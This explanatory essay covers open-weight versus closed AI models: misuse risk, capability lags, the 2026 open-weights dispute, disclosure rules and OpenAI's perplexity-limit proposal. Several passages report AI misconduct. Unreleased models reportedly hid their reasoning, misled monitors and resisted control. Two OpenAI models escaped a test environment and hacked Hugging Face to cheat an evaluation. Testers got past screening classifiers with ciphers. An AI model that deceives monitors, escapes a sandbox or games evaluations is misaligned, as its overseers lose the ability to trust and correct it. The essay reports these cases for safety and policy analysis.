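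5. **Consider how easily people could defend against the new risk.** Defenders can use AI models too, and they have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
6. **State the assumptions.** The analysis assumed that defenders would keep having better tools and would invest in using them, and that better models would not drastically change the balance.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) examined how much risk open-weight models add beyond closed models and existing tools such as web search. It found that the added risk was low in cybersecurity but substantial for fake sexual images of real people, where open models had already done clear harm, ran on an ordinary laptop or phone, and were hard to defend against. Six of the seven earlier misuse studies it reviewed had not covered all the steps needed to assess this added risk.

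The evidence for step 4 has changed since then. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, examined Kimi K3 with AISI. On a test of exploiting 41 flaws in part of the Chrome browser, K3 scored 32%, while GLM-5.2, previously the best open model for hacking, scored 24%. K3 never ran code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the strongest closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. But K3 completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended networks on its own if given initial access. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting such attacks.

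The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, so these results compare what the models can do, not what the public can get from them. K3 adds more than its scores suggest for an attacker who cannot get past a closed model's safeguards, but it may add little except privacy and a lower price for one who can. Someone who already had GLM-5.2, which reached step 11 of the simulated attack on average, gained in K3 a model that reached step 17. The marginal hacking risk from open models is therefore probably no longer low for badly defended organisations.

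Kapoor and colleagues did not offer the framework as a complete rule for deciding whether to release a model. It does not include a way to weigh the risk against the benefits, and it cannot cover risks nobody has thought of.

### How far open models lag behind closed ones

The marginal risk of an open model also depends on how long ago closed models reached the same level. Epoch AI estimated this lag for January to May 2026 using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, its researchers took the best open model and looked for the latest date when the closed frontier was not clearly ahead of it. They recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores and treated the closed frontier as not clearly ahead if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations.

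Under this lenient rule, the average lag was four months. It rose to six months when the open model's actual score had to be higher. Epoch's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

Epoch gave two reasons why the true lag could be longer. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, possibly because their developers optimise more aggressively for the public ones. The index also leaves out unreleased closed models. But *How far behind are open models?* identifies a bias that can make the lag look longer than it is when estimates are based on the first model to pass a certain score. That model has often been a bit lucky, and since benchmarks usually include more closed models, closed models get more chances to be lucky.

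AISI measured the lag for hacking alone and found it had narrowed from 6–10 months in most of 2025 to 4–7 months. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding flaws. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. The seven-month figure comes from the long simulated attacks, on which GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

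AISI considered the longer simulations weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. A model with the hacking skills may still get stuck in one because it cannot sustain a long plan. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought this larger gap fitted a wider pattern in which open models look strong but generalise less well than closed ones (*Import AI 465*, Clark, 2026). AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

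All these figures measure past lags. If today's open models match the closed models of four months ago, open models may still take more or less than four months to match today's closed models. AISI warned that its result did not predict when open models would match the recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, provides an early test. K3 averaged 17 steps in the simulated attack, well short of the 22 that Mythos Preview had managed in April and close to the 16 of Opus 4.6, which was a little over five months old when K3 was released. By this one measure, the lag had not shrunk to three months, and open models were still some way from the capability that had alarmed people.

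More recent estimates disagree. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, and Amazon's open model Ergo 177 days behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that Chinese models' lag might grow to nine months, because the United States has tightened rules on renting chips abroad and American companies have made distillation harder. It reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 47 on a widely used index, while Claude Fable 5.2, the leading public closed model, scores 65. A lag of three to nine months seems about right, with most measurements between four and seven.

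### How much time a closed developer's restraint buys

A developer that keeps its weights private prevents people from using its model without supervision. If the lag AISI measured holds, this protection lasts about four to seven months, after which a misuser can probably download a comparable model. As in the earlier calculation for public warnings, defenders who need $R$ months for repairs are exposed for $R - T$ months, where $T$ is now the number of months until comparable weights appear.

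| Time defenders need | Exposure if the developer publishes its weights at once | Exposure if comparable weights appear after 4 months | Exposure if they appear after 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | none | none |
| 9 months | 9 months | 5 months | 2 months |
| 45 months | 45 months | 41 months | 38 months |

The first row resembles the situation of a company like Mozilla, and the last resembles that of the volunteers who maintain open-source software. At their recent pace, the volunteers would clear only 9% to 16% of the flaws outstanding in November over four to seven months.

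For the delay to matter, defenders have to find the flaws, fix them and get users to install the fixes before the open weights are released. They need early access to the closed model and enough people to act on the results. AISI called the lag "preparation time" for this reason. A developer that tells nobody about its model mostly wastes this time.

Hiding technical details accounts for only part of these months. Open-weight developers would need time to buy chips and train a model even if they knew exactly how the closed one worked. If secrecy lengthened the lag from four months to five, it would reduce the exposure in the middle row of the table from five months to four. Nobody has measured how much secrecy adds to the lag, but rivals took only a little over four months to match o1 even though OpenAI had hidden most of its details.

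Open-weight developers can also extend the delay. The wait between announcing a model and publishing its weights has grown, according to an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, reported by @IT. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model, waited 96 days with Llama 3.1, and has never published the weights of a large model called Behemoth. RedMonk says the reasons for waiting have shifted from safety reviews to business. But one developer's caution achieves little if another publishes comparable weights first, as happened to OpenAI with GPT-2.

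### The dispute of July 2026

These questions were disputed publicly in the summer of 2026. On 16 July, Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted model and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that the model came close enough to the American frontier to unsettle Silicon Valley. According to PPC Land, reports emerged within a week that parts of the Trump administration were considering restrictions on Chinese models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's Greg Brockman avoided opposing a ban outright but told journalists on 23 July that "having more models is a good thing".

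The next day, 77 organisations published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google and OpenAI joined a day later, but Anthropic did not sign. By the end of that weekend, the letter had 235 signatories.

The signatories argued that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, encourage competition, and give customers control over their data. On security, they argued that defenders need models of comparable ability because attackers already use advanced AI, and that many outsiders examining a model will find weaknesses its developer missed. They said that closed models are not inherently safe, because people can steal or misuse them and outsiders may be unable to detect their failures. They conceded that weights are "beyond the original developer's control" after release and that modified versions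 are hard to trace.

In a statement for Anthropic on 27 July, Dario Amodei replied that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He added that banning American companies from using Chinese models would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His greatest fear was that an authoritarian government would build stronger AI than the United States, whether or not that government published the weights.

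Amodei thought open-weight models might be more dangerous than closed ones in the hands of people planning cyberattacks or biological attacks, because developers lose control of a model once its weights are released. He called for keeping advanced chips from China, acting against large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He acknowledged that the tests would have to be global to be effective, so China would need to take part.

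Neither Amodei nor the signatories wanted a ban, and Amodei accepted much of what their letter had said about access, competition and control. They disagreed about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thought it at least as likely to help attackers more, especially in biology, where an attacker might act quickly while defenders need years to develop and distribute a vaccine. He wanted to settle such questions by testing each model.

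A cybersecurity incident offers some support for the signatories' view. When attackers targeted Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, the company tried to get help from closed frontier models, but their safeguards blocked its requests. It used Z.ai's open GLM model instead, @IT reported. Closed developers could avoid some such failures by vetting defenders in advance, but a company already under attack cannot wait for approval. The incident does not show that open models help defenders more than attackers, since K3 complied just as readily with an attacker's requests.

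The letter is weaker on what should happen before a release. It praises openness for allowing "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", but protections introduced after a harm cannot recall weights that have already been released. Amodei's tests would at least take place before release. Both sides also had commercial interests in their positions. Anthropic sells access to closed models, while Nvidia, whose chief executive promoted the letter, releases open models partly to sell more chips.

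### The benefits of openness and the problem of irreversibility

Many of the claimed benefits of open weights are real but limited. Researchers need a model's weights to study its inner workings, and AISI itself uses open weights for some safety research. Open weights also let scientists repeat old experiments, which they cannot do once a company has retired a closed model. Open weights make outside scrutiny possible, but they do not ensure that anyone carries it out. Kapoor and colleagues also note that some research needs more than weights. For example, researchers need to know about the training data to find out whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training.

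Open weights also reduce concentration more in some markets than in others. Any company with servers can offer an open model, so competition pushes its price towards the cost of running it. On OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models, Chinese models' share of business use rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026, according to figures cited by RedMonk. But open weights do not make chips easier to produce, and still only a few companies can afford to train such models.

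The strongest objection to publishing a model's weights is that nobody can undo it if it proves to be a mistake. A developer that waits a year loses that year's benefits but can still publish the weights afterwards. Özcan and colleagues add that the absence of a catastrophe so far is poor evidence of safety, because capabilities are improving quickly. Waiting is therefore valuable, though less so if another developer is about to release a comparable model anyway.

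### Tiered release and release behind the frontier

Özcan and colleagues proposed a tiered system in which a developer's freedom to publish depends on the risk its model poses. Less capable models could be fully open, while developers of advanced ones could publish weights only if they had credible evidence that they could control the risks. This would avoid burdening developers of the many small models that pose little danger. Among the ten most downloaded text models in July 2025, the largest had about 400 times as many weights as the smallest.

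Some companies already keep their best models closed and release the weights of weaker ones. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open shortly after launching a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it kept proprietary. Alexandr Wang said that Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons.

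Others want the US government to encourage open-weight releases. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority because most capable open-weight models are now Chinese. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a trade in which AI companies would get the antitrust exemption they want, so that they could cooperate on safety and against distillation. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

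The marginal-risk framework supports releasing open-weight models that are no more capable than the best one already available. If an American company released an open-weight model no better at hacking than Kimi K3, attackers would gain almost nothing, because they could already download K3. Honest users would gain another option, possibly one that writes more secure code.

But the Manhattan Institute also wants these models to be strong enough to beat the Chinese ones, and a model that is better at programming is often better at hacking too. It concedes that the range of models both strong enough and safe enough may be narrow. Developers might also use marginal risk to justify a series of small steps. Each could truthfully say that its model was only slightly more capable than the last open one, but after ten such releases attackers would have a far more capable model. To prevent this, a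 government would have to set a fixed limit on dangerous capabilities, regardless of what other developers had already published.

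## What secrecy costs, and disclosure to some but not all

A government cannot enforce a limit on dangerous capabilities unless it knows what developers have built, and secrecy makes this harder to find out. Secrecy also disadvantages researchers, customers and the public, though they are neither misusing AI nor competing with the companies that build it.

### Safety claims that outsiders cannot check

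When Anthropic said in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release, most people could not check the claim. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reported that cybersecurity experts agreed the model's capabilities mattered, but not all believed the most alarming claims. Someone without access to a model can't tell whether its developer is exaggerating a danger to impress investors or understating one to make a sale.

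Testing a model without knowing how the developer made it works well for measuring capabilities. AISI measured Mythos's hacking abilities although Anthropic had not published its architecture. It works less well for checking claims about a model's honesty or obedience, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. A good result would be weak evidence if the developer had trained the model on similar tests, or had rewarded reasoning that merely looked harmless. An evaluator would have to see some technical details to rule this out.

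A developer could show withheld details to an evaluator privately. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases where private access worked and the companies didn't have to publish anything an attacker could use. David Rein, of the evaluation organisation METR, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI also gave British and American government testers non-public versions of the programs that screen requests. The testers found several ways past them, some using ciphers, and the companies used these findings to strengthen their safeguards.

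### What researchers lose, and the Transparency Index

Most independent researchers do not get this kind of access. Mertens and colleagues, for example, had to rely on outside estimates for 16 proprietary models. People who study copyright or AI's energy use have the same problem.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023, measures how much companies disclose. It scores each company on 100 indicators covering how it built its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. For the December 2025 edition, seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, submitted reports on themselves. The Index team wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

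*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* ranked IBM first with 95 points, and xAI and Midjourney last with 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and what happened after release.

The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025, but these figures are not fully comparable. In 2023 the team searched for public information (*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2024). In 2024 developers submitted reports, which sometimes disclosed new information, so part of the rise came from the change in method. For 2025 the team added indicators and made several existing ones stricter (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). It also scored four companies for the first time, including the two lowest scorers. Without those two, the average would have been about 45, so they account for less than a third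 of the fall. It is unclear how much of the rest reflects greater secrecy.

Many researchers study open-weight models instead of closed ones, but the Index found that DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba were fairly opaque even though they had published weights. Findings about an open model also may not hold for a stronger closed one.

IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything the Index covers and stay in business. But IBM does not build frontier models, so it has fewer secrets that a rival would want.

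### What exists inside the laboratories

The Index scores released models, not those that companies keep for themselves. In April, Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* suggested that companies might start routinely keeping their best models for internal use.

Four months later, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model called only "Model 2". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company said it used this model and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Model 2 was noticeably better at many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Anthropic had no plans to release it and said it routinely trains exploratory models that it does not intend to release.

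That is a reasonable answer for most experiments, because rivals would learn a lot about a company's plans from a public list of every test model, while the public would learn very little. It is a weaker answer for a model that writes much of a company's code and produces training data, because that model helps build its successors. Charnock and colleagues warn that if such a model were misaligned (pursuing goals its developers did not intend) or an attacker had tampered with it, it could skew safety research, plant weaknesses in code or poison the next model's training data.

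On 24 November 2026, Axios published an account of models inside OpenAI and Anthropic, based on more than two dozen sources. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* repeats its claim that some of these models had hidden how they reached their answers or had given misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. In some tests, the models were reportedly difficult or impossible to control. Some employees wanted their companies to stop training new models, while others thought the problems were fixable. According to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*, they were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

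The sources were anonymous, and outsiders cannot examine the models, so it's hard to say how common this behaviour was. Neither company denied it in its published reply. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. According to Business Today, Anthropic had also delayed the pre-training of a recent model to strengthen security.

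Anthropic's reply is correct, and it limits the safety benefit any company can claim from withholding a model. Withholding a model stops customers from misusing it, but doesn't stop a spy from stealing the weights, an employee from misusing the model, or the model itself from doing damage during a test. OpenAI had already acknowledged that two of its models escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation, and nothing OpenAI withheld from the public prevented this.

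A legislature cannot write sensible rules for systems it knows about only through anonymous leaks. Lawmakers learned about the employees' concerns from the press. Representative Greg Casar of Texas said the public deserved to hear from these employees directly, and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it indefensible to delay action until the following year.

### Kokotajlo's case against building advanced AI in secret

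Secrecy can also give a few people a great deal of power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, argued this in his April 2025 essay *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Kokotajlo expected that, by default, a company close to building it would tell only its own leaders and some government officials.

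He thought this would make two dangers worse. The first is that the company loses control of its AI. Only the experts inside the company could look for mistakes in its safety plan, and they would be few, busy and under pressure to agree with their managers. Thousands of capable people outside would not know there was anything to check. The second is that whoever controls the AI uses it to take power. Legislatures, courts and rival companies could not object, because they would not know about the plan.

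Kokotajlo once worried that announcing progress would make rivals race harder. He changed his mind because he came to expect rivals to race about as hard as they could anyway, and the Chinese government to find out about the progress regardless of what the American public was told. His example was the Manhattan Project, which stayed secret from the American public but not from the Soviet Union.

The comparison is a good one, but Stalin made an all-out effort to build a bomb only after Hiroshima, so spies' reports may have less effect on a rival government than an announcement would. Kokotajlo's point about safety does not depend on the comparison, because a company that consults nobody outside will miss problems whether or not its rivals are watching.

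Aschenbrenner's demand for government-grade secrecy and Kokotajlo's call for disclosure mostly concerned different information. Aschenbrenner wanted to protect the algorithms and weights. In a 2024 article for Time, Kokotajlo and the policy writer Dean Ball asked companies to disclose the capabilities of models in development, the goals they train models to pursue, and their arguments that the models are safe. A company could do all of this without publishing its architecture.

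Publishing the architecture would do little to spread power either. GPT-3's details were largely public, yet only well-funded companies built similar models. A second-tier laboratory could benefit from the details, but ordinary citizens would gain more from knowing what the leading company's AI can do and who gives it instructions.

### Safety as a cover for commercial motives

A company that cites safety when it withholds something may simply want to protect its business. In October 2025 the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, accused Anthropic's Jack Clark of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means shaping rules to favour the companies they are supposed to restrain.

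In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) thought that Clark and Dario Amodei sincerely believed what they said. He also quoted the commentator Liron Shapira, who agreed that Anthropic's staff were sincere but called the company hypocritical for building the technology it warns about. The same suspicion came up again in the dispute over open weights. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) pointed out that closed developers stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of open models. Sacks and other critics warned that safety rules could entrench the largest companies.

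Guessing at motives cannot settle whether a company keeps secrets for safety or for competitive advantage, and most executives probably have both motives. It is more useful to ask whether the withheld information would help a misuser. Knowing how many chips OpenAI used to train GPT-4 would not. Anthropic's descriptions of unrepaired software flaws would help, so there was a safety reason to withhold them even if secrecy also suited the company.

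The danger of misuse may justify keeping technical details off the internet, but it rarely justifies keeping them from a regulator who is legally bound to secrecy. A company that refuses to tell even the regulator needs a different reason, such as a real risk that the regulator will leak the details.

### Disclosure by recipient

Charnock and colleagues apply this idea to "internally deployed models", meaning models that do sensitive work inside a company, such as AI research or generating training data, whether or not the public can also use them. They suggest publishing summaries and giving the details to auditors and regulators. The table shows how they would divide some of the information.

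| Information about an internal model | What the public would get | What auditors or regulators would get |
|---|---|---|
| Its relation to released models | The same information after a short delay | Immediate disclosure |
| Its share of the company's computing power | A rough or normalised figure | Exact figures, under a confidentiality agreement |
| Its benchmark scores | Scores after each major update or every 90 days, whichever is sooner | The same |
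| The work it does | General categories, such as coding | The specific workflows, and how long the model works without human direction |

If a company announced that it had shifted much of its computing power to internal research, rivals might feel compelled to do the same. Charnock and colleagues would therefore have companies share such information only with auditors or regulators when publishing it might intensify a race.

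An auditor usually visits for a limited time and sees what the company chooses to show. METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks, for instance, relied on existing internal documents and the company's answers to METR's questions. An embedded evaluator would work inside the company and could notice things nobody had thought to write down. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting such evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

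Private disclosure also has weaknesses. Evaluators who depend on a company for access have a reason to stay on good terms with it. If they find something alarming, a confidentiality agreement may prevent them from telling anyone. Their independence depends largely on whether they can publish a conclusion, even one line long, without the company's permission.

Governments can be too secretive as well. In August 2026 critics objected that the White House had not published its framework for testing AI models. Officials have a good reason to hide the test questions, since developers could train their models to pass. That reason does not apply to the standard a model must meet or to the consequences of failing. Without knowing the standard, the public cannot tell whether a model passed because it is safe or because the test was easy.

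### What the EU, California and New York require

Three sets of rules already distinguish between what AI companies disclose to officials and what they disclose to the public. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and its final version closely follows the California law.

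| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the largest developers publish | Summaries of their safety framework and model reports, where these are needed to assess or reduce serious risks | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | Much the same as in California |
| What officials receive | A full report before a risky model's release, and technical documentation on request | Quarterly summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, and incident reports, normally within 15 days | Similar summaries, and incident reports within 72 hours |
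| How the rules treat trade secrets | Officials must keep them confidential, and public summaries may leave them out | The company may redact them from what it publishes, but must explain the redaction as far as it can and keep the full text for five years | The company may redact them on similar grounds |

None of these rules requires a company to publish its architecture or training methods. European officials can obtain the most detail, because the documentation they can request includes a model's size and the computing power used to train it. If a company under the AI Act withholds these figures from the public, the secrecy therefore hinders regulators less than it hinders researchers.

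California's SB 53 lets the company decide initially what counts as a trade secret. This makes over-redaction more likely, but the company must keep the original, which investigators can compare with the published version. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, which matters for people like Axios' sources.

The Code and SB 53 are both vague about models that companies use only internally. The Code asks for a description of how a company uses a model to develop and oversee other models, but Charnock and colleagues point out that neither the Code nor SB 53 specifies which facts about internal use a company must disclose. A company could probably comply with the California law by submitting a quarterly summary from which officials would learn very little about a model like Model 2.

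### Pachocki's figures

Two days before the Axios report, OpenAI disclosed something that no law required. In "Perplexity and Intelligence", published on 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity and agree on limits based on it.

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Suppose that a text has $N$ tokens, and that the model gave probability $p_i$ to the token that actually came next at position $i$. Then

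$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a log-perplexity of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Perplexity is $e$ raised to this number, which here is 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0.

OpenAI's figures come from internal code that it kept out of the training data. The table pairs them with the abilities that Pachocki associates with each level, according to his essay and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The middle column converts each score into the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to the right tokens, assuming that OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual.

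| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | 45% or more | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| An upgraded model | about 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.7 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

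The differences in score look small for such different abilities. Pachocki stressed that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. He expected more abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.7, but said that OpenAI did not know what they would be and might not be testing for them.

He also worried about how fast AI research might move. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year, and after the upgrade to the model at 0.76, answers arrived one after another in a single Slack thread. He thought fundamental advances in pre-training might come in similarly quick succession as soon as 2027. He expected the methods for checking a model's behaviour to get worse in the meantime, because models increasingly detect when people are testing them.

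He therefore proposed that developers commit to common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone was a successor to monitoring a model's written chain of thought. He wanted an industry standard to set a first limit and state what developers must achieve before passing it, and further limits would follow. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted that he did not say what the first limit should be or when it should apply.

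Pachocki admitted that the figures help competitors. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) inferred from the published graph that OpenAI's pre-training barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards. The graph also includes an internal model that is better than GPT-6.2. A rival that had concluded from its own experiments that pre-training was nearly exhausted would learn that it wasn't, which could be very valuable even though the graph doesn't reveal what OpenAI changed.

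The disclosure may also have served OpenAI's interests. Xataka's *OpenAI le ha puesto un número a la inteligencia de sus modelos* suggested that the disclosure kept the company in the news and let it set the terms on which others would follow.

### Objections to perplexity as a limit

Perplexity leaves out everything a developer does after pre-training. Mowshowitz attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to this later training, including the shift to reasoning models such as o1. A limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity might have allowed most of that progress. Pachocki listed this weakness and proposed adding other measurements, but he has not said which.

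A low perplexity score does not guarantee correct answers either. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, January 2026) proved that, under certain assumptions, a Transformer that predicts some text accurately and confidently must also get other text wrong while scoring well on it. The paper also showed that perplexity does not always favour the more accurate of two models.

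An invented example shows how this can happen. Model A always gives the right token a probability of 45% and a wrong one 50%, so its first choice is never correct, and its log-perplexity is 0.80. Model B gives the right token 60% nine times out of ten and 1% otherwise. Its first choice is correct 90% of the time, but its log-perplexity is worse, at 0.92, because log-perplexity rises steeply when the right token gets a very low probability. Real models are not this lopsided, so the example does not refute the broad trend in OpenAI's figures, but a small difference in log-perplexity between two companies' models may not show which is more capable.

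Comparing models from different companies is harder still, because companies use different training data and split text into tokens differently. Suppose one company's model splits a file into 1,000 tokens with a log-perplexity of 0.85, and another's splits it into 1,200 tokens with 0.75. The second model looks better per token, but its total for the file is worse, at 900 compared with 850. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* corrects for this by dividing both totals by the same number of tokens. With 1,000 tokens, the second model's score rises to 0.90.

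The correction accounts for tokens but not for the choice of text. OpenAI's models may predict OpenAI's code unusually well because they have learned from similar code, and no rival can run the test because the code is unpublished. If OpenAI published it, developers could train on it. An outside evaluator could test every company's models on a secret set of texts, but the set would have to be large. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that it had little held-out data. The difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was only 0.08, so an error of 0.02 would be a quarter of it.

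Equal improvements in perplexity may not mean equal improvements in capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares prediction scores with human reaction times, which are related to intelligence, but not linearly. Pachocki made a similar point about the lower end of the scale. Some of any text is unpredictable, though nobody knows how much, and as models approach that floor, small improvements in perplexity may mean large gains in ability. A limit would therefore need a generous margin.

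Despite these problems, Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed the disclosure and called perplexity a natural metric to track and set limits around. Mowshowitz thought it would be useful even if companies published only the trend among their own models, and he called on Anthropic to do so. Anthropic has said it prefers tests of what models can do, but according to Mowshowitz it has not named a specific alternative. Nathan Calvin, another commentator Mowshowitz quotes, suspected that the unredacted version of a METR report on Anthropic already contained the equivalent figures, though he had no inside information. If so, METR could check Anthropic's progress using figures unavailable to the public.

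### Whether sharing capability levels calms a race

Charnock and colleagues feared that some disclosures would make rivals speed up. In the 2013 race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, knowing that a rival is close makes the leader less careful, though Emery-Xu and colleagues found this only in highly decisive races. OpenAI's graph might frighten a rival that thought it was level with OpenAI, or reassure one that feared OpenAI was further ahead.

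These predictions apply to companies that can react as they like. If companies had agreed on a limit, they would also use the information to check whether the others were keeping to it. A company that can't see its rivals' models has to worry that stopping will leave it behind, so it may keep going even if it would prefer that everyone stopped.

An agreement would also require less information than Pachocki published. An embedded evaluator could measure each company's best model and announce only whether it had crossed the limit. Rivals would learn whether anyone was cheating, but not who was ahead or by how much, which is the knowledge that makes competition so dangerous in the 2013 model.

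A limit would make the leader wait while the others caught up, so several companies might be level when it was lifted, and that model predicts the fewest precautions in close races. Pachocki's milestones would partly address this, because if nobody may proceed until monitoring improves, every company at the limit has a reason to spend money on monitoring. But each also has a reason to declare the milestone met too early, so somebody other than the companies would have to judge whether it had been met.

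There is no agreement to check yet. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no other developer that had accepted the proposal, and Hindustan Times questioned whether Anthropic, which now answers to shareholders, or the developers of open-weight models would accept it. The open-weight developers could be the hardest to include. If they stayed out and continued to trail the frontier by four to seven months, anyone could download a model as capable as those of the participating companies about that long after those companies stopped at the limit.
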